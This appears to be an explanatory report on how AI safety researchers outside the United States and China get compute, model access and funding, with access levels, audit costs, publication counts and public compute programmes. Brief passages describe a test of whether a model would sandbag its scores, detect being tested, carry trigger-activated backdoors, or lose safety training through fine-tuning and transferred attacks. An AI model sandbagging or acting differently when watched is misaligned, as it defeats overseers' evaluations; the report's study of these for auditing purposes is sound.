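# Access to Computing Power, Models and Funding for AI Safety Researchers Outside the United States and China

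## What safety researchers need in order to study AI models

AI safety research consists of alignment research, which tries to make AI models do what people intend, and evaluation research, which measures what models can and will do. Both are largely experimental. Researchers make small changes to a model's training and observe the effects, question the model thousands of times, or examine the numbers inside it. They are most interested in frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which only a few companies build.

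Such experiments require computing power, access to a model and money. Computing power, or compute, is time on the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run models. Funders grant it, and cloud companies rent it out by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Many frontier models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service. Researchers usually use an API, a paid interface that lets their own programs send requests to the model. Other models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter them. Money pays for salaries as well as GPU-hours and API bills.

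People in a country without the computing power, model access and funding for safety research have to rely on tests that others ran, which raises questions about the legitimacy of AI oversight.

### How a shortage of one input wastes the others

Funding and computing power are of little use to a researcher who cannot get access to a suitable model. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve AI researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said that whether a project went ahead often depended on whether a suitable model was available. One of the seven needed to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), but fine-tuning the largest open-weight models was too expensive and complicated.

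Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous in biology or hacking. It ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors only to review the methods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it did so because the work needed infrastructure and expertise seldom found outside the major AI laboratories. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits what the academics told Bucknall and Trager, and it means that access to the weights alone would not have let outside assessors run the experiments.

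Researchers also have to pay to run evaluations. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) at about $40,000. A single run of one benchmark, GAIA, on a frontier model can cost $2,829, nearly three times the $1,000 in credit that Anthropic and OpenAI typically offered outside researchers in mid-2025.

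Too small a computing budget can also make a test's results misleading. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found in March 2026 that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do on hacking tasks. In one of its tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A group that could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated the model, which is the more serious error when testing for dangerous abilities.

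Stable funding is scarce even for established evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund.

Researchers also need model access because they now use frontier models to do research work, as well as studying them. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing "model access gap" between a developer's employees and outside safety researchers, who could direct large amounts of AI work towards safety if they had the same access.

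### Six levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary paid account to a full copy of the model. The list below is ordered roughly from the access most outsiders can get to the access almost none can get for a closed model. Each level is listed with a question that researchers cannot answer using the level before it.

1. Public API. A researcher can send prompts in bulk and count the answers. How often does the model change its view of a policy when the user claims to be conservative or liberal? The developer's documentation cannot settle that, and the model's outputs can.

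2. API with fine-tuning. Does a little further training strip out the model's safety behaviour? Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid it almost entirely. Prompting alone cannot show how a model will behave after retraining.

3. Pre-release access. Is the model dangerous enough that the developer should delay or change the release? Anyone who has to wait for the public version learns the answer after the public, criminals included, has the model too.

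4. Access with safeguards removed. The developer switches off its filters, or supplies a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. Did the model fail to explain a step in making a pathogen because it could not, or because it refused? For GPT-5, OpenAI had biology experts work through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and judge how far it would carry a novice.

5. Access to visible reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Does the model recognise that it is in a test? The evaluation group Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It answered correctly. But its reasoning showed clear signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of samples, against none in the comparison runs, as OpenAI reported. From the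 answers alone the result looked simply reassuring.

6. Access to weights and internal activations. Activations are the values a model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Does the model keep track of the user's politics at all? Casper and colleagues use this example. If a classifier cannot tell from the activations which side the user is on, that is fairly strong evidence that the model will not pander. Questioning the model can turn up cases of pandering, but it can never establish that there are none.

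The order is a simplification because a tester may, for instance, get an unreleased model but not be able to fine-tune it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by technical depth instead. They count pre-release testing, removed safeguards and visible reasoning as "black-box" access, because the tester sees only the model's output. Fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals make access "grey-box", and a full view makes it "white-box". They also argue that one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

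Anyone with the hardware already has the sixth level of access to open-weight models, but this level is very rare for closed models. The Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists one outside researcher with employee-level access at Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of the American safety organisation Redwood Research.

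### Structured access and the case against outside questioning

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) asked how developers could let people use an AI model without giving them a copy. Earlier debate about releasing models had focused on what information to publish or withhold. Under structured access, the model normally stays on the developer's servers. The developer sets rules on who may use it and for what, and adds technical barriers against copying or altering it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API.

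The idea allows for serious research. A scientist could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer could run it on the private model and send back the results. But the developer can withdraw access at any time, which nobody can do with published weights. Shevlane rightly counted this as a safety advantage, though it is also a risk for a group planning three years of work on a particular model.

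Shevlane considered the objection that structured access centralises power in the developers. One reply is that open release lets users do as they like with a model but gives them no say over how others use it. Another is that people who already have power often gain most from a freely available technology. An employee, for example, cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane proposed placing access decisions inside a wider framework in which governments or independent bodies set the rules. The proposal doesn't specify which government, which matters a good deal to researchers who are not citizens of the developer's home country.

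Bucknall and Trager then sorted 66 safety papers, dating from 2020 to early 2023, by how the researchers had accessed their models. Of 37 papers from companies, 26 relied on models the organisation had built itself. Of 18 academic papers, only one did, while ten used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, which partly explains the large share of company papers but is unlikely to account for the contrast between company and academic researchers. Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs" that would let trusted outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities, and would give them stable model versions and better information about what they were testing.

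Casper and colleagues went further and argued that questioning a model from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a small fraction of them, so they find only the problems they think to look for. They cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. And when auditors ask a model to explain a decision, the explanation often does not match how the model reached it. White-box access, which lets auditors examine the model's internals, permits stronger methods. For example, auditors can use the model's gradients (a measure of how small changes inside the model or its input affect the output) to search for inputs that make it fail. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running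 this kind of search on an open model and then using the results against the closed ones.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They pointed out that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks, and shows how the system would actually behave in use. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since neither paper claims that less than black-box access is enough, and Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

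### What auditing proposals asked for in 2026

By 2026 the debate had shifted to how much access researchers should get, for how long and at what price. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. It also notes that the infrastructure companies have put in place falls short of what is possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), however, finds little consensus on protocols, scope or disclosure for outside assessments.

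Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators also need information and time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, which is enough time to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed scheme, which has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit supports. They stress that the costs are loose estimates, and their dates for the upper two levels assume heavy investment soon.

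| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box use of several model versions, with visible reasoning and filters on or off | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
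| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, data and hardware, including at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. Even AAL-1 includes more than a public API offers, and it costs more than most university groups could raise for a single study. Ordinary outside researchers still often rely on black-box use of released systems, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

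### The major AI powers and the countries in between

The United States and China host the leading AI developers and most of the compute. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute comparison, five are American-owned (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and two are Chinese (DeepSeek and Zhipu AI).

Britain, the European Union, Singapore and Canada are less well placed than the United States and China but better placed than countries such as Malawi. They have public bodies with technical staff who evaluate advanced models, and they help to write the methods that others use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists all four among the network's ten members, alongside the United States; China is not a member. Britain's institute has tested models before release, and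 the EU can put obligations on developers that sell there. No company that controls a leading frontier model has its headquarters in any of the four, so their deepest access depends on a foreign company's consent or on laws that apply across borders.

Where researchers live, where the chips are, and who decides on access are separate questions, though discussions of this subject often conflate them. The answers can differ for a single project. A researcher in Accra can rent GPUs in Virginia to study a Chinese open-weight model, and the main obstacle is the price. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Its London staff count towards Britain's research workforce, but their presence gives the British government no control over the models.

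Distance is a weak reason to refuse researchers access through an API, since the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. It matters more for the deepest audits, which Casper and colleagues suggest holding in secure rooms on company premises, because auditors would have to travel and get visas. The precedent they cite suggests that this is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency sends out more than 300 nuclear inspectors from about 80 countries.

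In most cases, the developer decides who gets access to a model. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, called developers the gatekeepers of access programmes, free to favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. Governments can overrule developers, either to restrict access or to allow it. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted restrictions on its model Fable 5, and users around the world regained access the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. More funding or computing power would not have restored access sooner for researchers abroad.

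## How concentrated safety research and computing power are

The United States and China lead in both safety research and computing power. Their lead in computing power is larger, especially if data centres abroad count towards the country whose companies run them.

The broadest count of safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. For 2019 to 2024, ETO finds 11,829 English-language safety articles with an author at an American organisation (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one (12%). No other country has more than 5%.

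| Country | Safety articles | Share of safety articles | Share of most-cited safety articles | Share of all AI articles | Safety articles per 100 AI articles | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 14% | 4.5 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 25% | 1.5 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 3.9 | 139% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 3.2 | 119% |
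| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 10% | 1.2 | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3.4 | 137% |

The figures per 100 AI articles come from dividing one ETO count by another, and the rest are ETO's own. ETO's *Documentation* defines the most-cited articles as the 10% from each year with the most citations. Among these, the combined share of the United States and China rises from 33% to 46%. Singapore is not among the ten countries with the most safety articles, but it has 3% of the most-cited ones. It depends heavily on Nanyang Technological University, which contributed to 75 of its 165 most-cited articles. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten on either measure.

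### Problems with the counts

An article counts once for every country where at least one of its authors works. A paper by two researchers in Texas and one in Beijing adds one to both the American and Chinese totals. Because of this double counting, the share of articles with an author in either country must be somewhat below 33%.

Missing information has the opposite effect, and probably a bigger one. When ETO does not know where an article's authors work, the article still counts towards the world total but may not count for any country. The ten leading countries account for at most 57% of safety articles. Japan is tenth, with 931 articles, so at least 26 more countries would have to publish as much as Japan to make up the remaining 43%. That is implausible, so a large part of the remainder must be articles with no known affiliation.

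Better records probably explain part of the rise from 33% to 46%. The ten leading countries have 57% of all the safety articles but 74% of the most-cited ones, presumably because well-known papers have better records. That alone would raise every leading country's share. Comparing the two largest producers only with the rest of the top ten reduces this problem. The United States and China have 59% of the top ten's safety articles and 63% of its most-cited ones, so the most-cited articles are only slightly more concentrated than safety articles overall.

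ETO assigns researchers to the country where they work, regardless of nationality. It counts a Kenyan researcher at Stanford as American, and an American who moves to Tokyo as Japanese from then on.

The count also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. ETO says Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, so China's 12% is too low by an unknown amount. The count omits research that companies and armed forces do not publish, too.

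ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that no journal or standard category marks the limits of AI safety research, so ETO wrote its own definition and had staff at its parent research centre test it by labelling articles. A machine-learning model then applied the definition to the whole collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which analyses an earlier edition of the data, describes the definition as "very broad", covering security and related concerns, and notes that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

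The ranking of companies shows how broad the definition of safety research is. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, comes eighth, ahead of Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although Baidu took tenth place with only 76 articles. A ranking based on tests of frontier models would look very different. The gap is partly due to the leading developers publishing selectively. A commenter on the forum post *How much of AI labs' research is safety* objected that the important question is how much frontier language-model work goes to safety, and that little of that work is public.

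### Safety compared with AI research as a whole

In ETO's count of all English-language AI articles, which uses the same method and years, China has the largest share at 25%, followed by the United States with 14% and India with 10%. Among the most-cited AI articles, China has 33% and the United States 24%.

Safety research seems about as concentrated as AI research as a whole. The two largest producers have smaller raw shares of safety articles than of AI articles, at 33% against 39%, and 46% against 57% among the most-cited. But affiliations seem to be missing more often for safety articles, which would lower the raw safety shares. Of the articles from the top ten producers, the two largest have 59% in safety and 56% in AI.

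The United States publishes 4.5 safety articles for every 100 AI articles, Germany 3.9 and China 1.5. ETO applies its language limit to both safety articles and AI articles, so the limit would explain China's low rate only if Chinese safety researchers were more likely than other Chinese AI researchers to publish solely in Chinese. This is possible for work on domestic regulation.

The ranking for AI as a whole is the same in a second dataset. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) avoids double counting by splitting the credit for each paper, so a paper with three authors working in the United States and one in Chile counts as three quarters of a paper for the United States and one quarter for Chile. By this count, China had 35.9% of AI publications in 2025, the United States 12.0% and India 9.8%. These shares cover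 only publications with known affiliations, about 51% of the total, which may partly explain why China's share is higher than in ETO's data. They also cover only one recent year, after a period of rapid Chinese growth.

In 2000 the positions were reversed, with the United States at 27.6% and China at 4.9%. Hung finds that AI publishing has become more concentrated since 2013, almost entirely because of China's rise. The countries that led in 2000 have not become more dominant.

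### How fast the ranking is changing

Safety research is changing at least as quickly. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. If each country's output grew at a steady annual rate, ETO's six-year totals imply that the United States went from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, China from about 460 to 2,100, and India from about 65 to 1,000. These are rough reconstructions, but on any similar path the American lead over China was far smaller in 2024 than the six-year totals suggest.

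India's percentage growth is so high partly because it started from almost nothing. Its articles have also had less influence so far, with only about 4% among the most-cited tenth for their year, compared with about 14% for both the United States and China. ETO compares articles with others from the same year, so the difference is not explained by India's articles being newer. Still, India increased its output nearly sixteenfold in five years, so it is not permanently shut out of the field, at least as ETO defines it.

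Most of the fall in the American share of safety research between the older and newer editions of the data cannot be real. The older edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, gave the United States 30% of safety articles and 44% of the most-cited ones, compared with 21% and 30% in the new edition. Thirty percent of the older edition's roughly 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles, more than the 11,829 in the new edition. That count should have risen, because the new edition only drops 2018, when the field was small, and adds 2024, so ETO must have changed how it identifies or attributes articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes more accurate affiliation data and a new classification of research fields. The growth rates are safer evidence of American decline because they come from a single edition.

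### Where the computing power is

Nobody publishes a full list of the world's AI chips, so researchers have counted the places where cloud companies rent them out. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) took a census of the "cloud regions" of six large American and Chinese providers. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres that a provider offers to customers as a single location. The study sorted countries into three classes.

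- Compute North countries host hardware suited to developing AI, which mainly means training models.
- Compute South countries host hardware better suited to inference, which means running models that somebody has already trained.
- Compute Desert countries host no public cloud AI hardware at all.

A safety researcher could use the hardware in a Compute South country to query an open-weight model, but might struggle to retrain a large one. Researchers can also rent chips abroad, so a country's class is a better guide to what its government can regulate than to what its residents can study. Lehdonvirta and colleagues were also mainly interested in regulation, and argued that states with AI hardware on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI.

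The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that staff at some Kenyan start-ups work at night, when renting computing power overseas is cheaper. It also describes Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the University of Córdoba in Argentina, who does AI research in a converted classroom with outdated chips.

The Decoder's article covers a later study by the same researchers, which added three European cloud companies. The article puts the number of countries with specialised AI data centres at 32, while ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which quotes the study at length, puts it at 33. Of the 225 cloud regions in the study, 132 had AI chips. Twenty-four countries had hardware for training and nine had hardware for inference only, which leaves about 160 countries with neither. Brazil was the only country in South America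 with either kind, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

The United States had 26 of the 132 AI regions on its territory, China 22 and the European Union 27, but American companies operated 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The census covered only American, Chinese and European firms, so it would have missed any Indian or Brazilian operator. Smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets, according to the study. Even so, the gap between the 26 regions in the United States and the 87 operated by American companies is too large to be a result of which firms the census covered.

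Counting regions also gives a small site the same weight as an enormous one. The United States has 20% of the AI regions, but an industry estimate puts its share of the world's computing power at 54%.

### Data centres abroad and the companies that run them

That estimate appears in Richardson, Yi and colleagues' *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), the most detailed study of who runs data centres outside the United States. They looked for projects in 193 countries and found 775, some finished and others only planned, in 123 of them. They used an AI search tool to find news articles, announcements and industry reports, then checked the entries by hand. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so they used the size of the investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

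American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. For projects that mentioned AI, the figures were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which accounted for 5% of the value, although projects in China are especially likely to be missing from the data.

The 48% is uncertain because Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment value. The American share within their data could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because they began with a list of well-known cloud companies, many of them American, and so were more likely to miss a small local operator than Amazon or Microsoft.

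Ownership matters because governments claim authority over companies as well as territory. A data centre in Nairobi is subject to Kenyan law, but if an American company runs it, the United States can also make demands of that company. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored in any country. Richardson and colleagues caution that control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation as well as a legal claim. Still, a government that pays for a data centre at home to be independent may get less independence than it expected if it hires a foreign company to run it.

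This means a foreign government may still have power over a research group's local GPUs. Most evaluation work would never attract that government's attention. The risk is greater for groups in countries that are in a dispute with the United States or China, and those groups are also likely to have the fewest alternatives.

### Concentration by company

Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to a handful of large American technology companies, mainly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI. Companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

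Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading American-owned developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
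| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A researcher with 10,000 GPU-hours can run eight GPUs day and night for just over seven weeks. OpenAI's entire fleet would use that much in about 21 seconds. Roughly half of the fleet's work in 2025 was serving customers, so perhaps 40 seconds is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's own research.

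These five developers still do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of it goes to cloud customers and to products such as search and advertising. A researcher with enough money could rent some of the chips that the frontier developers don't use.

### How much of a developer's computing power goes to safety

Almost no data exist on this question, but in September 2026 Anthropic released three measures of the pace of AI development, including one of how it divides its computing power. About 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

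The 6% estimate covers one week at one company, which is a small sample. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that it relied on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool without assessing each task separately. Some work would be hard to classify even with perfect records, because making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic also cautioned, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The 6% is therefore a poor measure of how many people work on safety or how hard they try. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the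 company.

The number looks low beside earlier promises and proposals, though they aren't directly comparable. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI far more capable than humans, but that fixed stock soon became a small part of its total. In 2024 a group of prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but budgets include salaries as well as computing power.

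The absolute amount is more relevant to outside researchers. If half of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 went to research and development, six percent of that half would be about 36,000 H100s running continuously, or six million GPU-hours a week. The real amount in July 2026 was probably higher, because Anthropic's spending on computing power had been doubling about every six months and Gan calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers took at most 38% of it. The small share that Anthropic uses for safety may well be more computing power than many countries have for all their public research, and Anthropic's employees decide how to use that share.

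### What these figures can say about cause

Countries with a lot of computing power tend to publish a lot of safety research, but the computing power may not be the cause. Both are common in rich countries with strong universities and large technology companies. Research may also attract computing power, because cloud companies build data centers where they expect customers, including researchers.

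China is the best evidence that hardware alone does not explain how much of a country's AI research concerns safety. It has far more AI infrastructure than Germany or Britain and publishes about six times as many AI articles as either, yet a much smaller share of its articles concern safety. What universities reward, what funders pay for and how worried researchers are about AI must explain some of that difference, though ETO's data do not measure these factors. Germany's rate shows that a country can devote much of its AI research to safety, broadly defined, without having a leading developer.

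India's rapid growth in safety articles also does not show that Indian researchers can now test frontier models before release, or that they have been invited to. Many kinds of work within ETO's definition need only a modest computer and a public model. The growth is still good news for anyone who feared that a few countries would always do all the safety research.

Migration makes it even harder to establish cause. If a researcher leaves Argentina for California because the GPUs are there, Argentina's lack of computing power has helped to concentrate the field, but the data would show only one more American author. They would look the same if the researcher had moved for a higher salary or to work with a particular model. ITPro mentions the departure of talented developers as one harmful effect of the gap in infrastructure, but neither the census nor ETO's tables track individual careers.

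None of these datasets covers model access or research funding by country, so they cannot show which of the three shortages matters most. Cases where one shortage eased while the others stayed the same would provide better evidence. A public programme that gives researchers GPU-hours but no salaries or special access to closed models comes close to such a case.

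## Public computing programmes and who may use them

Governments mainly supply researchers with computing power by buying supercomputers and allocating time on them, or by paying part of the bill when researchers rent GPUs from private companies. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and India all have such programmes. India charges academics well below the market price, and the other four charge them nothing. But all five expect the researcher to work at, or at least with, an organisation inside the country or bloc.

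The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers time on machines at American universities and laboratories, and credits from companies. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will get $35 million over five years to run the operations centre (Bruch, 2026).

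The United States hosts more AI computing power than any other country but offers little of it through NAIRR. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally funded machines open to applicants, which together have 1,360 Nvidia GPUs of the H100 generation. That total leaves out older chips, the companies' contributions and the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, which have their own application routes. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has four times as many GPUs in a single machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448. AIRR's second machine, Zenith at Cambridge, replaced an older one in October 2026, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. Japan has a public machine with 6,128 GPUs, according to *An Evaluation Framework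 for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

The EU's programme grew out of EuroHPC, a joint body that buys supercomputers for its member countries. The programme's AI Factories combine supercomputers with staff who help users, and EuroHPC had chosen 19 factories by October 2025. Some non-EU countries, such as Norway, also take part, which makes this the most international of the five programmes.

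In 2024, Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. Canadian academics mostly use clusters coordinated by the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. Every eligible professor gets a modest default share and can compete for more each year.

India's public computing programme relies on private suppliers. The country has committed $1.3 billion to AI initiatives, including shared compute and training, according to *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026). By the end of 2025, the IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of around ₹65 ($0.75) per GPU-hour, after a subsidy of up to 40%. That average covers chips that vary widely in power, so the newest ones may cost more.

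The American and British entries below describe 2026. Most of the details for the other three date from 2025.

| Programme | Size | Price to the user | Who may apply | How it allots time | Is safety a named purpose? | Researchers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 1,360 H100-class GPUs on federal machines, older chips, company credits | Free | Academics, non-profits, public bodies and some companies | Peer review, then matching to a machine | Partly: "interpretability, security and trust" | No, but foreign citizens at US organisations mostly qualify |
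| AIRR (Britain) | 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI, plus Zenith | Free for academics; companies fund part of the project | Staff of British universities, companies and public bodies | Staff or peer review, then a partial lottery | No | No; the work must take place in Britain |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Free for academic research and small companies' innovation projects | Organisations in participating countries | Routes by size for companies, separate calls for science | Only as "trustworthy AI" | Only from participating countries |
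| Canadian public compute | C$2 billion announced in 2024 | Free for academics; smaller companies get part of the cost back | Canadian academics; separate fund for companies | Default share, plus a yearly competition | No | As collaborators, if a Canadian professor sponsors them |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 | About ₹65 an hour on average | Indian students, academics, start-ups and public bodies | Application through a national portal | Yes, as a separate strand of the mission | No |

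Location is a bigger obstacle than citizenship. A Kenyan doctoral student at the University of Michigan can use most of NAIRR but would lose that access by moving back to Nairobi, even if the project and supervisor stayed the same. Researchers who need GPUs therefore have one more reason to emigrate.

### Safety has slipped down the list of priorities

NAIRR began as something close to a safety programme. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call for proposals emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with aims that included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and assuring that a model "obeys safety guarantees". Healthcare, the environment and education came second.

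ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a national laboratory computing centre's copy of the later call, listed safety as one of 13 focus areas by May 2024, alongside cancer treatment and the electricity grid. The January 2026 list has six areas and no longer includes the word "safety". The closest area combines AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". Testing models for security and trust remains among the example projects that Dahan and colleagues give, so a safety researcher can still make a fair case, but now competes directly with people who want to use AI for physics or medicine.

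The British calls have never made AI safety a priority. UKRI invites work on algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and explain their decisions, which covers part of the field. Its staff also ask how each project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions (such as growth and clean energy) or other policy priorities. The British government's *AI open access call* (2026), which is for larger projects, favours fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A team that wanted a million GPU-hours to study how deception arises during training would have had to present the project as a contribution to scientific discovery.

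These choices are defensible, because cancer researchers also need GPUs and governments have to justify the expense to voters. But they mean that expanding public compute will not expand safety research in proportion.

### From proposal to GPU-hours

When a researcher at a US university requests several thousand GPU-hours on NAIRR to study an open-weight model, reviewers expect a calculation of how much compute the project needs, preferably based on tests on similar hardware. A researcher without such hardware can request a start-up project, which gives up to three months on one machine. NAIRR reviews start-up requests within two weeks.

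The full proposal is under three pages and sets out the scientific goal, the compute estimate, the help needed and the team's experience. NAIRR accepts proposals at any time and reviews them about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. At least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee then matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce the amount of compute or move a project to different hardware. NAIRR notifies applicants within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. The researcher then has 12 months to use the computing time.

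Those waits, from Dahan and colleagues, are upper limits, and many applicants may hear sooner. But the programme used to promise faster answers. Under the 2024 call, requests submitted by the 15th would be answered by the end of the month, while the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the end of the following month.

NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that contributes resources, and in January 2026 the contributors included Anthropic and OpenAI. Applicants can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the private partners if they want only government-funded resources, but not if they want credits for a company's closed model. The company may therefore learn about a critical study before it begins, which matters more for safety research than for most fields. NAIRR also requires open publication, which suits most research but is awkward for someone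 who expects to find a new way of getting dangerous instructions out of a model.

Access is faster in Britain, where successful applicants to the smallest route, Gateway, should be on the machine about a month after applying. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours for use within three months. Programme staff sort applications into three tiers every fortnight. They serve the top tier first, giving priority to newcomers and using a partial lottery if there isn't enough computing time for everyone in it. Some of the middle tier may then get time by lottery.

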